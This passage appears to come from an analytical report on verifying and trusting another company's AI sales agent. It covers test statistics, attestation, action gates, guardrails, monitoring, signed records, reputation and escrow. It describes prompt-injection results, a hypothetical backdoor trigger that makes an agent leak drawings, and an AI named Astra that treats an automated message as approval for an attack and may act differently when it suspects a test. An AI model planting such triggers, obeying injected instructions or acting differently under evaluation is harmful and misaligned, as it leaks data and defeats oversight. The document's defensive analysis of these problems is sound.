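If the true failure rate were as high as the 0.3% bound, the chance of at least one failure in the next 1,000 dealings would be 95%. The true rate may well be lower. If every value of *q* seemed equally likely before the tests, this chance is about 50%.

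A single order needs far fewer tests. Fourteen tests without a failure put the upper bound on the failure rate below 20%, the highest rate the manufacturer can accept when only the deposit is at stake. If the drawings are also at stake, the limit is 5%, which takes 59 such tests. An auditor could run those in an afternoon. It is harder to ensure that the tests are independent, that later inputs resemble them, and that nobody chooses an input because it will cause a failure. The bounds depend on all three assumptions.

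It is easy to overestimate how independent tests are. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection thousands of times* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a large collection of attacks may largely repeat one attack, and that training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack. If the auditor's 1,000 tests were 20 different attacks in 50 wordings each, and the wording made no difference, they would amount to 20 tests. The upper bound would then be 14%, nearly three times what the manufacturer can accept for its drawings. The Opus 4.6 figures also show dependence. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, at least one of 200 attempts would almost certainly succeed, but more than a fifth of attackers failed.

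An agent may also behave differently in a long conversation than in a test that sends it a single message. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* describes tests of 15 models from five companies. Attackers succeeded against GPT-5.4 in 2.7% of cases with one hostile message and in 24.7% over a longer conversation. For Claude Opus 4.6, the rate rose from 3.6% to 16.2%. For Amazon's Nova Micro, it fell from 64.9% to 30.9%, so a ranking from single messages wouldn't reliably carry over to conversations. These tests attacked base models directly, so they are only indirect evidence about leaked drawings. But a negotiation over valve housings takes many messages, and an auditor who tests the sales agent one message at a time could get misleading results.

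The third assumption, about deliberate selection, is the hardest to defend. A thousand clean tests can show that bad inputs are rare among ordinary ones, but not that they are hard to find for someone looking for them. In Gray Swan's competition, the number of successful attacks rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so participants showed no sign of running out of ideas. Some attack templates also worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several model families. Dziemian and colleagues add that newer attacks easily get past defences with a reported attack success rate of 0%. Even without a new kind of attack, the 129 clean browser scenarios for Opus 5 would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3%, if each counts as one independent test.

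A code identity may even help the attacker. If the sales agent is a commercial product, the attacker can use its attestation evidence to identify the build, buy the same one, test thousands of documents on it in private, and send the supplier only one that works.

#### When the agent can recognise a test

A model can behave differently in tests and in use without any change to its files if it responds to clues about which situation it is in. Ordinary software can do this too. The program in Volkswagen's diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution during them, and its hash would have been the same in the laboratory and on the road.

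AISI gives this as the main limitation of its Astra results. The model may have noticed signs of a simulation and acted differently as a result. The error could go in either direction, since a model might behave better when it suspects an observer, or worse when it concludes that nothing is real. Based on its transcripts and earlier incidents, AISI thinks Astra might attempt the same behaviour outside a simulation. An auditor of the sales agent can make tests harder to recognise by using real past orders, but can't easily show that the model never recognises them.

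#### Triggers hidden in the weights

Someone may also have planted the difference in behaviour deliberately. A *backdoor* is a response that a model has been trained to give to a particular trigger. Suppose a contractor trains the sales agent's adapter on past quotations and a few hundred invented ones, in which any enquiry containing a certain 12-character code gets a reply with every stored drawing attached. The agent behaves normally until someone sends the code.

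A hash check can't find this trigger, because the backdoor was already in the weights when the auditor hashed them. The agent's hash matches the reference value, so attestation would guarantee that the backdoor was still in place. Random testing would almost certainly miss the trigger too, because there are nearly 5 × 10¹⁸ codes of 12 letters and digits, and a billion random tests would have about one chance in five billion of including the right one.

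Chu cites BackdoorLLM, a benchmark with eight ways of planting backdoors, and NeuroStrike, an attack on individual neurons that survives the human-feedback training developers use to improve a model's conduct. Chu also states a theorem that a control at one layer of an agent cannot detect an attack confined to another layer. This is plainly true of hashes, since the hash of the weights is the same whether or not the agent has just received the trigger. Attested training could establish which records went into the adapter, and an auditor could then search them for suspicious examples. The search would help if the contractor's additions looked odd, but less if they looked like ordinary quotations.

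### Rules that limit actions

The manufacturer can avoid much of this problem by asking for a program that stops harmful choices from taking effect, instead of trying to predict what the model will choose. Let *S* be the set of permitted actions. A gate between the model and its tools carries out the action *aₜ* if it is in *S* and blocks it otherwise. Every action that takes effect is then in *S*, whatever the agent reads, remembers or draws at random.

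That statement covers all future inputs, including those an attacker picks, and it depends only on the gate. The gate can be a short program that an auditor reads in a day, and its hash is part of the code identity. If the hardware isn't compromised and every tool call has to pass through the gate, the manufacturer can infer something about how the agent will behave next month from a measurement taken today. Backdoors in the weights don't weaken this inference, because it doesn't depend on the weights.

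A spending cap is the simplest example. The manufacturer could limit its own purchasing agent to £10,000 a day without a human signature, so a hidden instruction to pay £40,000 would fail. A cap on each payment would let through four payments of £10,000, so the gate has to keep a running daily total that nobody can reset by restoring an old file.

The gate also has to verify human approval. Help Net Security reports that in AISI's simulations, Astra frequently sought approval for an attack. An automated message left the decision to the model, and Astra sometimes took this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that a person probably hadn't written the message. If the gate required a colleague's digital signature, the model would not have to judge whether it had approval.

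More elaborate rules track information as it moves through the agent. In *information flow control*, the program labels each piece of data, for instance "confidential to the pump maker" or "from an untrusted sender", and anything derived from the data inherits the label. A rule can then stop text with the first label from reaching any outside address, and text with the second from triggering a payment. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* says that Microsoft's FIDES uses this approach to block indirect prompt injection deterministically. *AI Identity* describes a policy language, MAPL, for rules about which tools an agent may use, in what order and under what conditions. Checkpoints at each tool apply the rules before the action happens.

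With such a rule, the stockist's PDF does much less harm. The agent still follows the hidden instruction, but the gate won't send the drawings to an unlisted address. If the gate blocks every way the agent could leak them, the agent can put only the manufacturer's deposit at risk, and the confidence the manufacturer needs falls from 95% to 80%.

The weakness is in the choice of *S*. A gate can check an address, an amount or a label, but a program cannot test, at the moment of sending, whether the recipient will use the drawings only for this order. Many harmful actions are also of a permitted kind. In one of the competition's scenarios, the injection makes an email assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary. Marking messages as read is part of the assistant's job, and a rule against it would make the assistant useless. *AI Identity* makes a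 related point about *behavioural contracts*, formal lists of what an agent must and must not do, which a program enforces while the agent runs. An agent can satisfy every clause and still pursue an aim its counterparty would object to.

### Filters that have learned what is unsafe

Where nobody can write an exact rule, a developer can use a second model as a filter to judge each message or action. The code identity covers this filter, but the filter's decisions depend on its inputs, just as the agent's do.

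*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (March 2026) applies attestation to such a filter. All the agent's inputs and outputs pass through the filter, which is a public, measured program, while the agent itself, including its system prompt, stays private and unmeasured.

The prototype ran OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on Amazon's cloud, with GPT-5.1 as its model. The paper reports an average added delay of 34%, though the average over all its tests is nearer 30%. Producing the evidence took about a tenth of a second, and checking it took five milliseconds.

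The researchers also simulated tampering by changing a line of the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the signed document in 100, and the reply in another 100. Verification detected every change, as expected of working hashes and signatures. This shows that a developer can't skip the guardrail undetected. None of these trials tested whether unsafe content could get past a guardrail that was running unaltered.

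In tests, the content filter Llama Guard 3 caught 54% of unsafe replies, and 41% of the cases it flagged were harmless. If 1% of an agent's output were unsafe, a filter with that catch rate would reduce the unsafe share only to 0.46%. A hostile developer who tried three different unsafe messages would have an 84% chance of getting at least one through, even without first testing them on the public filter, if the filter's errors are independent. The tests used a collection of toxic conversations, so they don't show how well any filter would recognise a dishonest promise about a deposit.

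Two features of the design reduce its value to the pump maker. In the prototype, Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so the measurement covered the instruction to consult Llama Guard but not the model's weights. Under the paper's design, the verifier decides whether to trust such services. The design also doesn't try to keep requests and replies secret from the agent's developer. A supplier could read the drawings as they arrived, even while its agent produced valid evidence that a guardrail was checking the agent's language.

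A spending cap and a content filter can therefore have equally good attestations but support very different conclusions. The manufacturer can infer from the cap's hash that no payment will exceed the limit, but it can infer from the filter's hash only that the filter will classify its input. It then also needs the filter's error rate, which brings all the difficulties of a test record. Learned filters are still useful behind hard rules, where they can catch some of the careless or clumsy attempts that the rules allow.

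### Attesting what the agent did

*Attestation is All You Need* describes AEGIS, a system that attests to an agent's observed actions. It is designed for scientific computing clusters, where an agent with valid credentials may read a poisoned file and start sending data out. AEGIS is meant to detect the effects of such injections, but it is not expected to stop all of them.

Each agent gets a signed profile of what its task requires. A profile for the sales agent might allow it to read the pump maker's folder, connect to three addresses and send two megabytes a day. A monitor in the operating system records the files the agent opens, the programs it starts, its connections and the number of bytes it moves. Every second, the monitor signs a summary, and a central verifier compares it with the profile. Depending on how serious a violation is, AEGIS slows the agent down, cuts off its access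 to shared files, suspends it, or ends the job and cancels its credentials. The verifier also compares agents to detect when one leaves data in a shared folder for another to send out.

In tests on a real machine, AEGIS detected all four types of attack in all three trials of each. In separate simulations, detection depended heavily on the profile. A version that checked only file paths caught none of the four attacks, and AEGIS without an optional list of known injection phrases caught three. It raised no false alarms over 42 harmless actions, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 7% if the actions were independent. A busy agent may take thousands of actions a day, so a rate near 7% would produce many false alarms.

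AEGIS offers no protection against anything the profile doesn't forbid, as its designers acknowledge. If the supplier writes the profile, the manufacturer needs to see it, or at least an audit of it. The monitor counts bytes but can't read encrypted traffic, so a drawing sent out in small pieces through a permitted connection, such as the one to the company that runs the model, would look like normal work unless it exceeded the volume limit. The record covers only the machines that AEGIS monitors.

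In the case of the stockist's PDF, the agent sends the drawings to an address outside its profile. AEGIS would detect this, but at its usual setting it would take about half a second, and the drawings might already have gone. Help Net Security reports that 38% of the 100 agents in the June assessment complete irreversible actions before any monitoring could plausibly respond. The manufacturer would have a signed record of when the drawings left and where they went, which it could use in a claim against the supplier.

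## Records, reputation and liability after the exchange

A record of when the drawings left helps the manufacturer only if it can get a copy the supplier hasn't edited. Normally each company keeps its own log of what its agent did. If the order falls through and the supplier keeps the deposit, an arbitrator may see one log in which the supplier promised a refund and another in which the deposit was non-refundable.

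### A record that both companies sign

Mih (2026), in *Bilateral Attestation of Cross-Organization Agent Actions*, proposes an exchange that leaves both companies holding the same signed evidence. Older business messaging standards provide signed receipts, but these prove only that a message arrived, not what the recipient did about it. Mih's exchange has four moves, which could go as follows for the pump order.

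1. *Request.* The purchasing agent signs an order for the valve housings with its material terms, including a refundable deposit and a ban on using the drawings for anything else. The signed request names the supplier and contains a nonce, a timestamp and an expiry time. The manufacturer can't later deny having asked for the housings on these terms.

2. *Constraint check.* The sales agent verifies which company is asking and applies fixed rules at the point where the order would take effect. For example, it might check that the price is above the supplier's minimum and that the factory has capacity.

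3. *Signed result.* The sales agent signs a statement that refers to the request by its hash, gives the result of each rule, and records what happened. The possible outcomes include "executed", "denied" and "escalated", which means that the agent passed the decision to a human.

4. *Acknowledgment.* Each company signs for receipt of the other's statement. This doesn't mean that it agrees with the contents.

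Suppose the manufacturer cancels in the fourth week and sends a second signed request, for its £40,000. The sales agent signs a refusal, stating that it is refusing because the factory has already started cutting metal. An arbitrator could then establish that the manufacturer asked for the money, that the supplier refused, and whether the agreed terms allowed it to refuse for that reason. The supplier also has to include a hash of its complete set of rules and a result for every rule, so it can't leave out a rule that favoured the manufacturer.

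A refusal can also count in the supplier's favour. If a customer asks for another company's drawings and the sales agent declines, the supplier has proof, signed by that customer, that its controls worked.

If the supplier does not answer, the manufacturer can register its half of the exchange in a public log, marked as unanswered. Mih treats this record as stronger evidence against the supplier if somebody can confirm that the request arrived. Registration also lets outsiders check that neither company has shown different people different versions of the record, though a log with readable names would reveal who trades with whom.

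The exchange can't force the supplier to pay or ensure that a signed statement is true. For example, the sales agent could sign "executed" for a refund that never reaches the bank. A companion draft, *An Agent Action Capsule Profile for SCITT* (Mih, 2026), therefore distinguishes an action an agent has attempted from a result somebody has observed. Leaked drawings are a harder case because the supplier can copy them without any request from the manufacturer, leaving no exchange to record.

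None of this requires code identity. The signatures bind companies, whatever software they run. The evidence is only as reliable as the link between each key and its company, and Mih leaves that link to existing identity systems. Attestation could still strengthen the third move. The supplier signs the rule results itself, so hardware evidence that an audited program produced them would make them harder to fabricate.

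The proposal is an individual draft dated 19 July 2026. It has no formal standing at the IETF and expires on 20 January 2027. It doesn't define a wire format, which would specify exactly how to write each message as bytes. Two companies couldn't build compatible agents from the draft alone, because they might encode the same terms differently and get hashes that don't match.

### TRACE

Another kind of record relies on hardware instead of the other company's signature. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is an open format for records of what an agent ran and did. The company OPAQUE led its development. The Linux Foundation (2026), a non-profit that hosts open-source projects, announced on 25 August that it would take over governance of the format. The announcement names AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute (TII) in Abu Dhabi as co-developers,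 though TII (2026) describes Microsoft's role as support. OPAQUE sells confidential computing services, and AMD and Intel sell the hardware that signs the records, so all three would gain if the format were widely adopted.

The software package *TRACE v0.1* comes with an example record for a payments agent. It is a single Entity Attestation Token with these main entries:

- the agent's workload name, and the model's name, version and weights hash
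- the type of TEE and its measurement
- a hash of the policy, and whether the system was enforcing it
- the confidentiality class of the data
- the number of tool calls and a hash of their transcript
- how somebody built the software, and a verifier's verdict on the evidence
- a link to an entry in a public log.

The additions to an ordinary attestation that are useful to the manufacturer are the policy and the tool transcript. The record contains only the transcript's hash, so the supplier would also have to provide the transcript itself. The manufacturer could then check that nobody had removed a call that emailed a drawing, provided the system had recorded every call. The example also includes a weights hash for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a closed model. A supplier that rents such a model through an API can't compute that hash and would need to get it from the developer.

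Mboizi (2026), in *Linux Foundation Takes Stewardship of TRACE to Build Trust in AI Agents*, notes that a record doesn't prove that the model's decisions were correct, safe or lawful, and that TRACE doesn't protect a TEE against side channels. TRACE also wouldn't stop a supplier that had extracted its processor's attestation key from signing false records.

There is little evidence of use so far. The Linux Foundation reports nearly 135,000 downloads in the first ten weeks from PyPI, the main repository for Python software, while OPAQUE (2026) reports slightly more than 135,000. Automated build systems can download the same package many times a day, so the number of organisations behind these downloads could be far smaller. Infosecurity Magazine (2026) calls it early interest from developers, which seems about right. TII says it plans to serve as a reference deployment, but no production user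 appears in the August announcements. The June package was a developer preview, with a warning that later versions might not be compatible.

### The value of the next order

Records can affect conduct before anything goes wrong, if the supplier expects future customers to see them. The simplest case is two companies that keep trading with each other. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a company gets 3 if it defects while the other cooperates, 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. Suppose each company cooperates until the other defects, and then defects forever. Let *δ* be the weight of the next round relative to the present one. If the rounds are equally valuable and there is always an 80% chance of another round, *δ* is 0.8.

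Cooperating forever is worth 2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + …, or 2/(1 − *δ*). Defecting now is worth 3, followed by 1 in every later round, or 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Cooperation therefore holds if

2/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*)

which simplifies to *δ* ≥ ½. The companies don't need to read each other's code, and the supplier may rewrite its agent every night. It keeps its word because it would lose more later than it would gain today.

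Two strangers who meet once have a *δ* of zero, so this argument gives them nothing. A shared reputation can take the place of a long relationship if future customers learn how the supplier treated this one and refuse to cooperate with it. They won't always find out. Let *v* be the probability that they learn of a given defection. Defecting gains the supplier 1 now and, if word gets out, costs it 1 in every later round. Cooperation then pays if

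*vδ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 1, or *δ* ≥ 1/(1 + *v*)

A missing deposit is obvious, so *v* is close to 1 and *δ* still has to exceed only about one half. If the manufacturer had only a 5% chance of tracing a leaked drawing to the supplier, *δ* would have to exceed 95%. Reputation therefore protects the deposit much better than it protects the drawings.

The payoffs in the table also understate the temptation to cheat. Suppose the supplier earns an honest profit of £5,000 per order (an invented figure) and would lose all its business if it kept a £40,000 deposit. Honesty would pay only if the supplier expected at least eight orders, including this one. A supplier could meet that condition for years, then stop meeting it when it decided to close down or when a customer offered an unusually large deposit. For the same reason, a long record of small orders is weak evidence of how a supplier will handle a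 large one.

### What a reputation should attach to

Anyone who keeps such records has to decide whose record each order belongs in. If the record attaches to the code, every update starts a new one. If the supplier handles 20 orders a week and updates its agent every Friday, no build gets past 20 orders, far short of the 59 clean ones the manufacturer would want to see with its drawings at stake. A dishonest supplier could also escape a bad record by changing one character of the code.

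A record for the code has an advantage when many companies run the same product, because it pools their orders. A thousand suppliers with 20 orders a week each would produce 20,000 orders in the week before the next update, which is a lot of evidence about whether the build mixes up customers' files. The record is little help in predicting whether a particular supplier will return a deposit, and it will not include any leak that nobody has traced.

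A record attached to the operator survives updates. It also belongs to the party that can respond to a penalty, since a company, unlike a build, can lose future sales. But the record may not cover the agent now in use. A supplier that has filled 500 orders honestly through human staff may have put its first AI agent into service yesterday. Its record is good evidence that it will return the deposit, but not that its agent will ignore instructions hidden in a PDF.

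| Record kept for | After an update | How to escape a bad record | Use to a new customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Starts again | Change one character | Evidence on reliability, across all users of the build |
| Operator | Continues | Set up a new company | Evidence on honesty, but little on a new agent |
| Each pairing of operator and build | Starts again | Change one character | Very specific, but usually based on few orders |
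| Operator and build, separately | Operator's part continues | Set up a new company | Both kinds of evidence |

Keeping separate records for builds and suppliers looks best, and it also helps to assign blame. If drawings leak from thirty suppliers that run the same build, the build is the likely cause, whereas a leak from only one of them points to that supplier. Keeping both records requires knowing which build handled each order, and attestation can supply that fact. Code identity is then used to sort the evidence about past conduct and doesn't have to predict anything by itself.

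Existing proposals combine code identity and reputation in different ways. *ERC-8259*, a draft for the Ethereum blockchain, registers an agent under a payment wallet and a hash of its model, and keeps a reputation for the resulting ID. If a new model requires a new registration, the operator can shed its record by registering again. *AGTP-TRUST* (2026) describes a score, signed by a governance authority, that can combine attestation with behavioural history and the opinions of other agents. An agent without cryptographic verification can still earn a high score, but the draft keeps its verification level separate so that a counterparty can consider both. That separation is sensible, because a good attestation could hide a record of unpaid refunds if both were combined in a single number. The proposal is still changing, and Hood (2026) published a newer version, *AGTP Trust and Verification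 Specification*, on 30 October.

Designers of a reputation system also have to decide how to treat newcomers. Microsoft's *AgentMesh Trust and Coordination* gives an unknown agent a default score and requires it to complete a handshake before it takes part. If the default is higher than the score of an agent with a bad record, that agent gains by starting again under a new identity. A low default removes that incentive but also penalises honest newcomers. Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick analysed this trade-off in 2001 and concluded that some distrust of newcomers is unavoidable when identities are easy to replace.

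Reputations can also be fraudulent. Mih regards records signed by both parties as the best evidence for a reputation system, but two signatures don't show that the signers are independent. One person could own two companies, have them sign records of a hundred orders that never took place, and give both a spotless history.

### Escrow, bonds and liability

The manufacturer can also change what the supplier stands to gain, without having to predict how it will behave. With *escrow*, a third party holds the £40,000, pays the supplier when the housings arrive and returns the money if the order falls through, so the supplier can't keep the deposit without delivering. The manufacturer doesn't need to know anything about the sales agent's code, but it does need a trustworthy escrow company and a way to settle disputes over whether the housings match the drawings.

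Escrow is a problem if the supplier wanted the deposit to buy metal, because it can't spend the money while it is held. A bank guarantee is an alternative, in which the supplier receives the money and its bank promises to repay it if the supplier doesn't.

Neither arrangement protects the drawings, because the supplier has to see them to do the work. With the deposit safe, the manufacturer still risks losing £150,000 to save £10,000, so its threshold falls only from 95% to about 94%.

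For the drawings, it could ask the supplier to post a *bond*, a sum that the supplier forfeits if it misuses them. If misuse would gain the supplier *g*, and the manufacturer can prove it with probability *v*, the bond *D* deters misuse when

*D* > *g*/*v*

Suppose the supplier could sell the drawings for £30,000 and the manufacturer had a 10% chance of proving it. The bond would have to exceed £300,000 and stay in place for as long as the drawings were worth selling. At 8% simple interest, tying up £300,000 for three years costs £72,000, several times what the order saves the manufacturer. A bond against the supplier keeping the £40,000 deposit, with a 95% chance of proof, would need to be only about £42,100 and last five weeks, which costs about £320 at the same interest rate.

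A bond works even against an anonymous stranger, as long as someone trustworthy holds the money and decides whether it is forfeited. Legal liability only works if the manufacturer knows which company to sue and where its assets are. A supplier with only £20,000 can lose no more than that, even if the judgment is for £190,000. The bilateral record would make the case easier to prove, but it wouldn't make suing in a foreign court cheaper or quicker.

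The supplier probably couldn't escape liability just by blaming its software. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on wrong information from the airline's chatbot. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The case was a small consumer claim, so it doesn't settle who pays when a criminal hijacks one company's agent and another company suffers the loss.

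Penalties deter deliberate breaches, but an honest supplier's agent may follow a hidden instruction without the supplier choosing it. Penalties can still compensate the manufacturer after such an attack. If the contract makes the supplier pay whatever the cause, they also give the supplier a reason to install a gate that blocks unlisted addresses. An insurer covering that risk might well charge less for an agent that could attest to such a gate.

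### Whether the agent's claims are true

The manufacturer may still receive cracked housings even if the supplier's agent is honest, the supplier is solvent and a deposit is in escrow. CCTI's *Trust infrastructure for AI agents* starts from this kind of problem. (CCTI is Kleppmann's Centre for Cryptographic Trust Infrastructure, announced on his blog on 7 October 2026 and by the centre itself on 9 November.) In its example, a supplier's agent claims that the company meets the buyer's specification, has a low carbon footprint and is financially stable. The records behind all three claims are confidential.

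Code identity can't verify an agent's claims about things outside its program. An attested sales agent may repeat a false figure about a factory from the supplier's database, because the hash covers only the program that reads the figure.

CCTI plans two components. One ties data to its source, and the other proves something about the data without revealing it. Suppose a sealed electricity meter at the factory signs its readings *x*₁ to *xₙ*, and an inspector signs the number of housings made, *N*. If each unit of electricity causes *f* kilograms of emissions, the supplier could give a zero-knowledge proof that

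*f* × (*x*₁ + … + *xₙ*) / *N* ≤ 3 kg

If the factory used 120,000 kilowatt-hours of electricity, at 0.2 kg of emissions each, to make 10,000 housings, the true figure would be 2.4 kg per housing. The manufacturer would learn only that emissions from electricity were no more than 3 kg per housing, without learning how much the factory produces.

Kleppmann acknowledges that cryptography can only prove how one number relates to another. In the example, customers must still trust the meter and the inspector. The supplier could run half its machines from a second, unmetered connection, or bribe the inspector, and the proof would still be valid. The proof reduces a broad question about the supplier's honesty to narrower questions about a meter and an inspector, which may be easier to answer because many customers can rely on the same meter and inspector.

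The centre is a collaboration between the University of Cambridge, the non-profit SINE Foundation, the research group Ink & Switch and the startup Light Squares. CCTI's central hypothesis is that such proofs will let agents reach agreements that they couldn't reach otherwise. Even if this is right, a proof of financial stability would rest on past accounts. It could show that the supplier was able to afford to return the £40,000, but not that it would return it.
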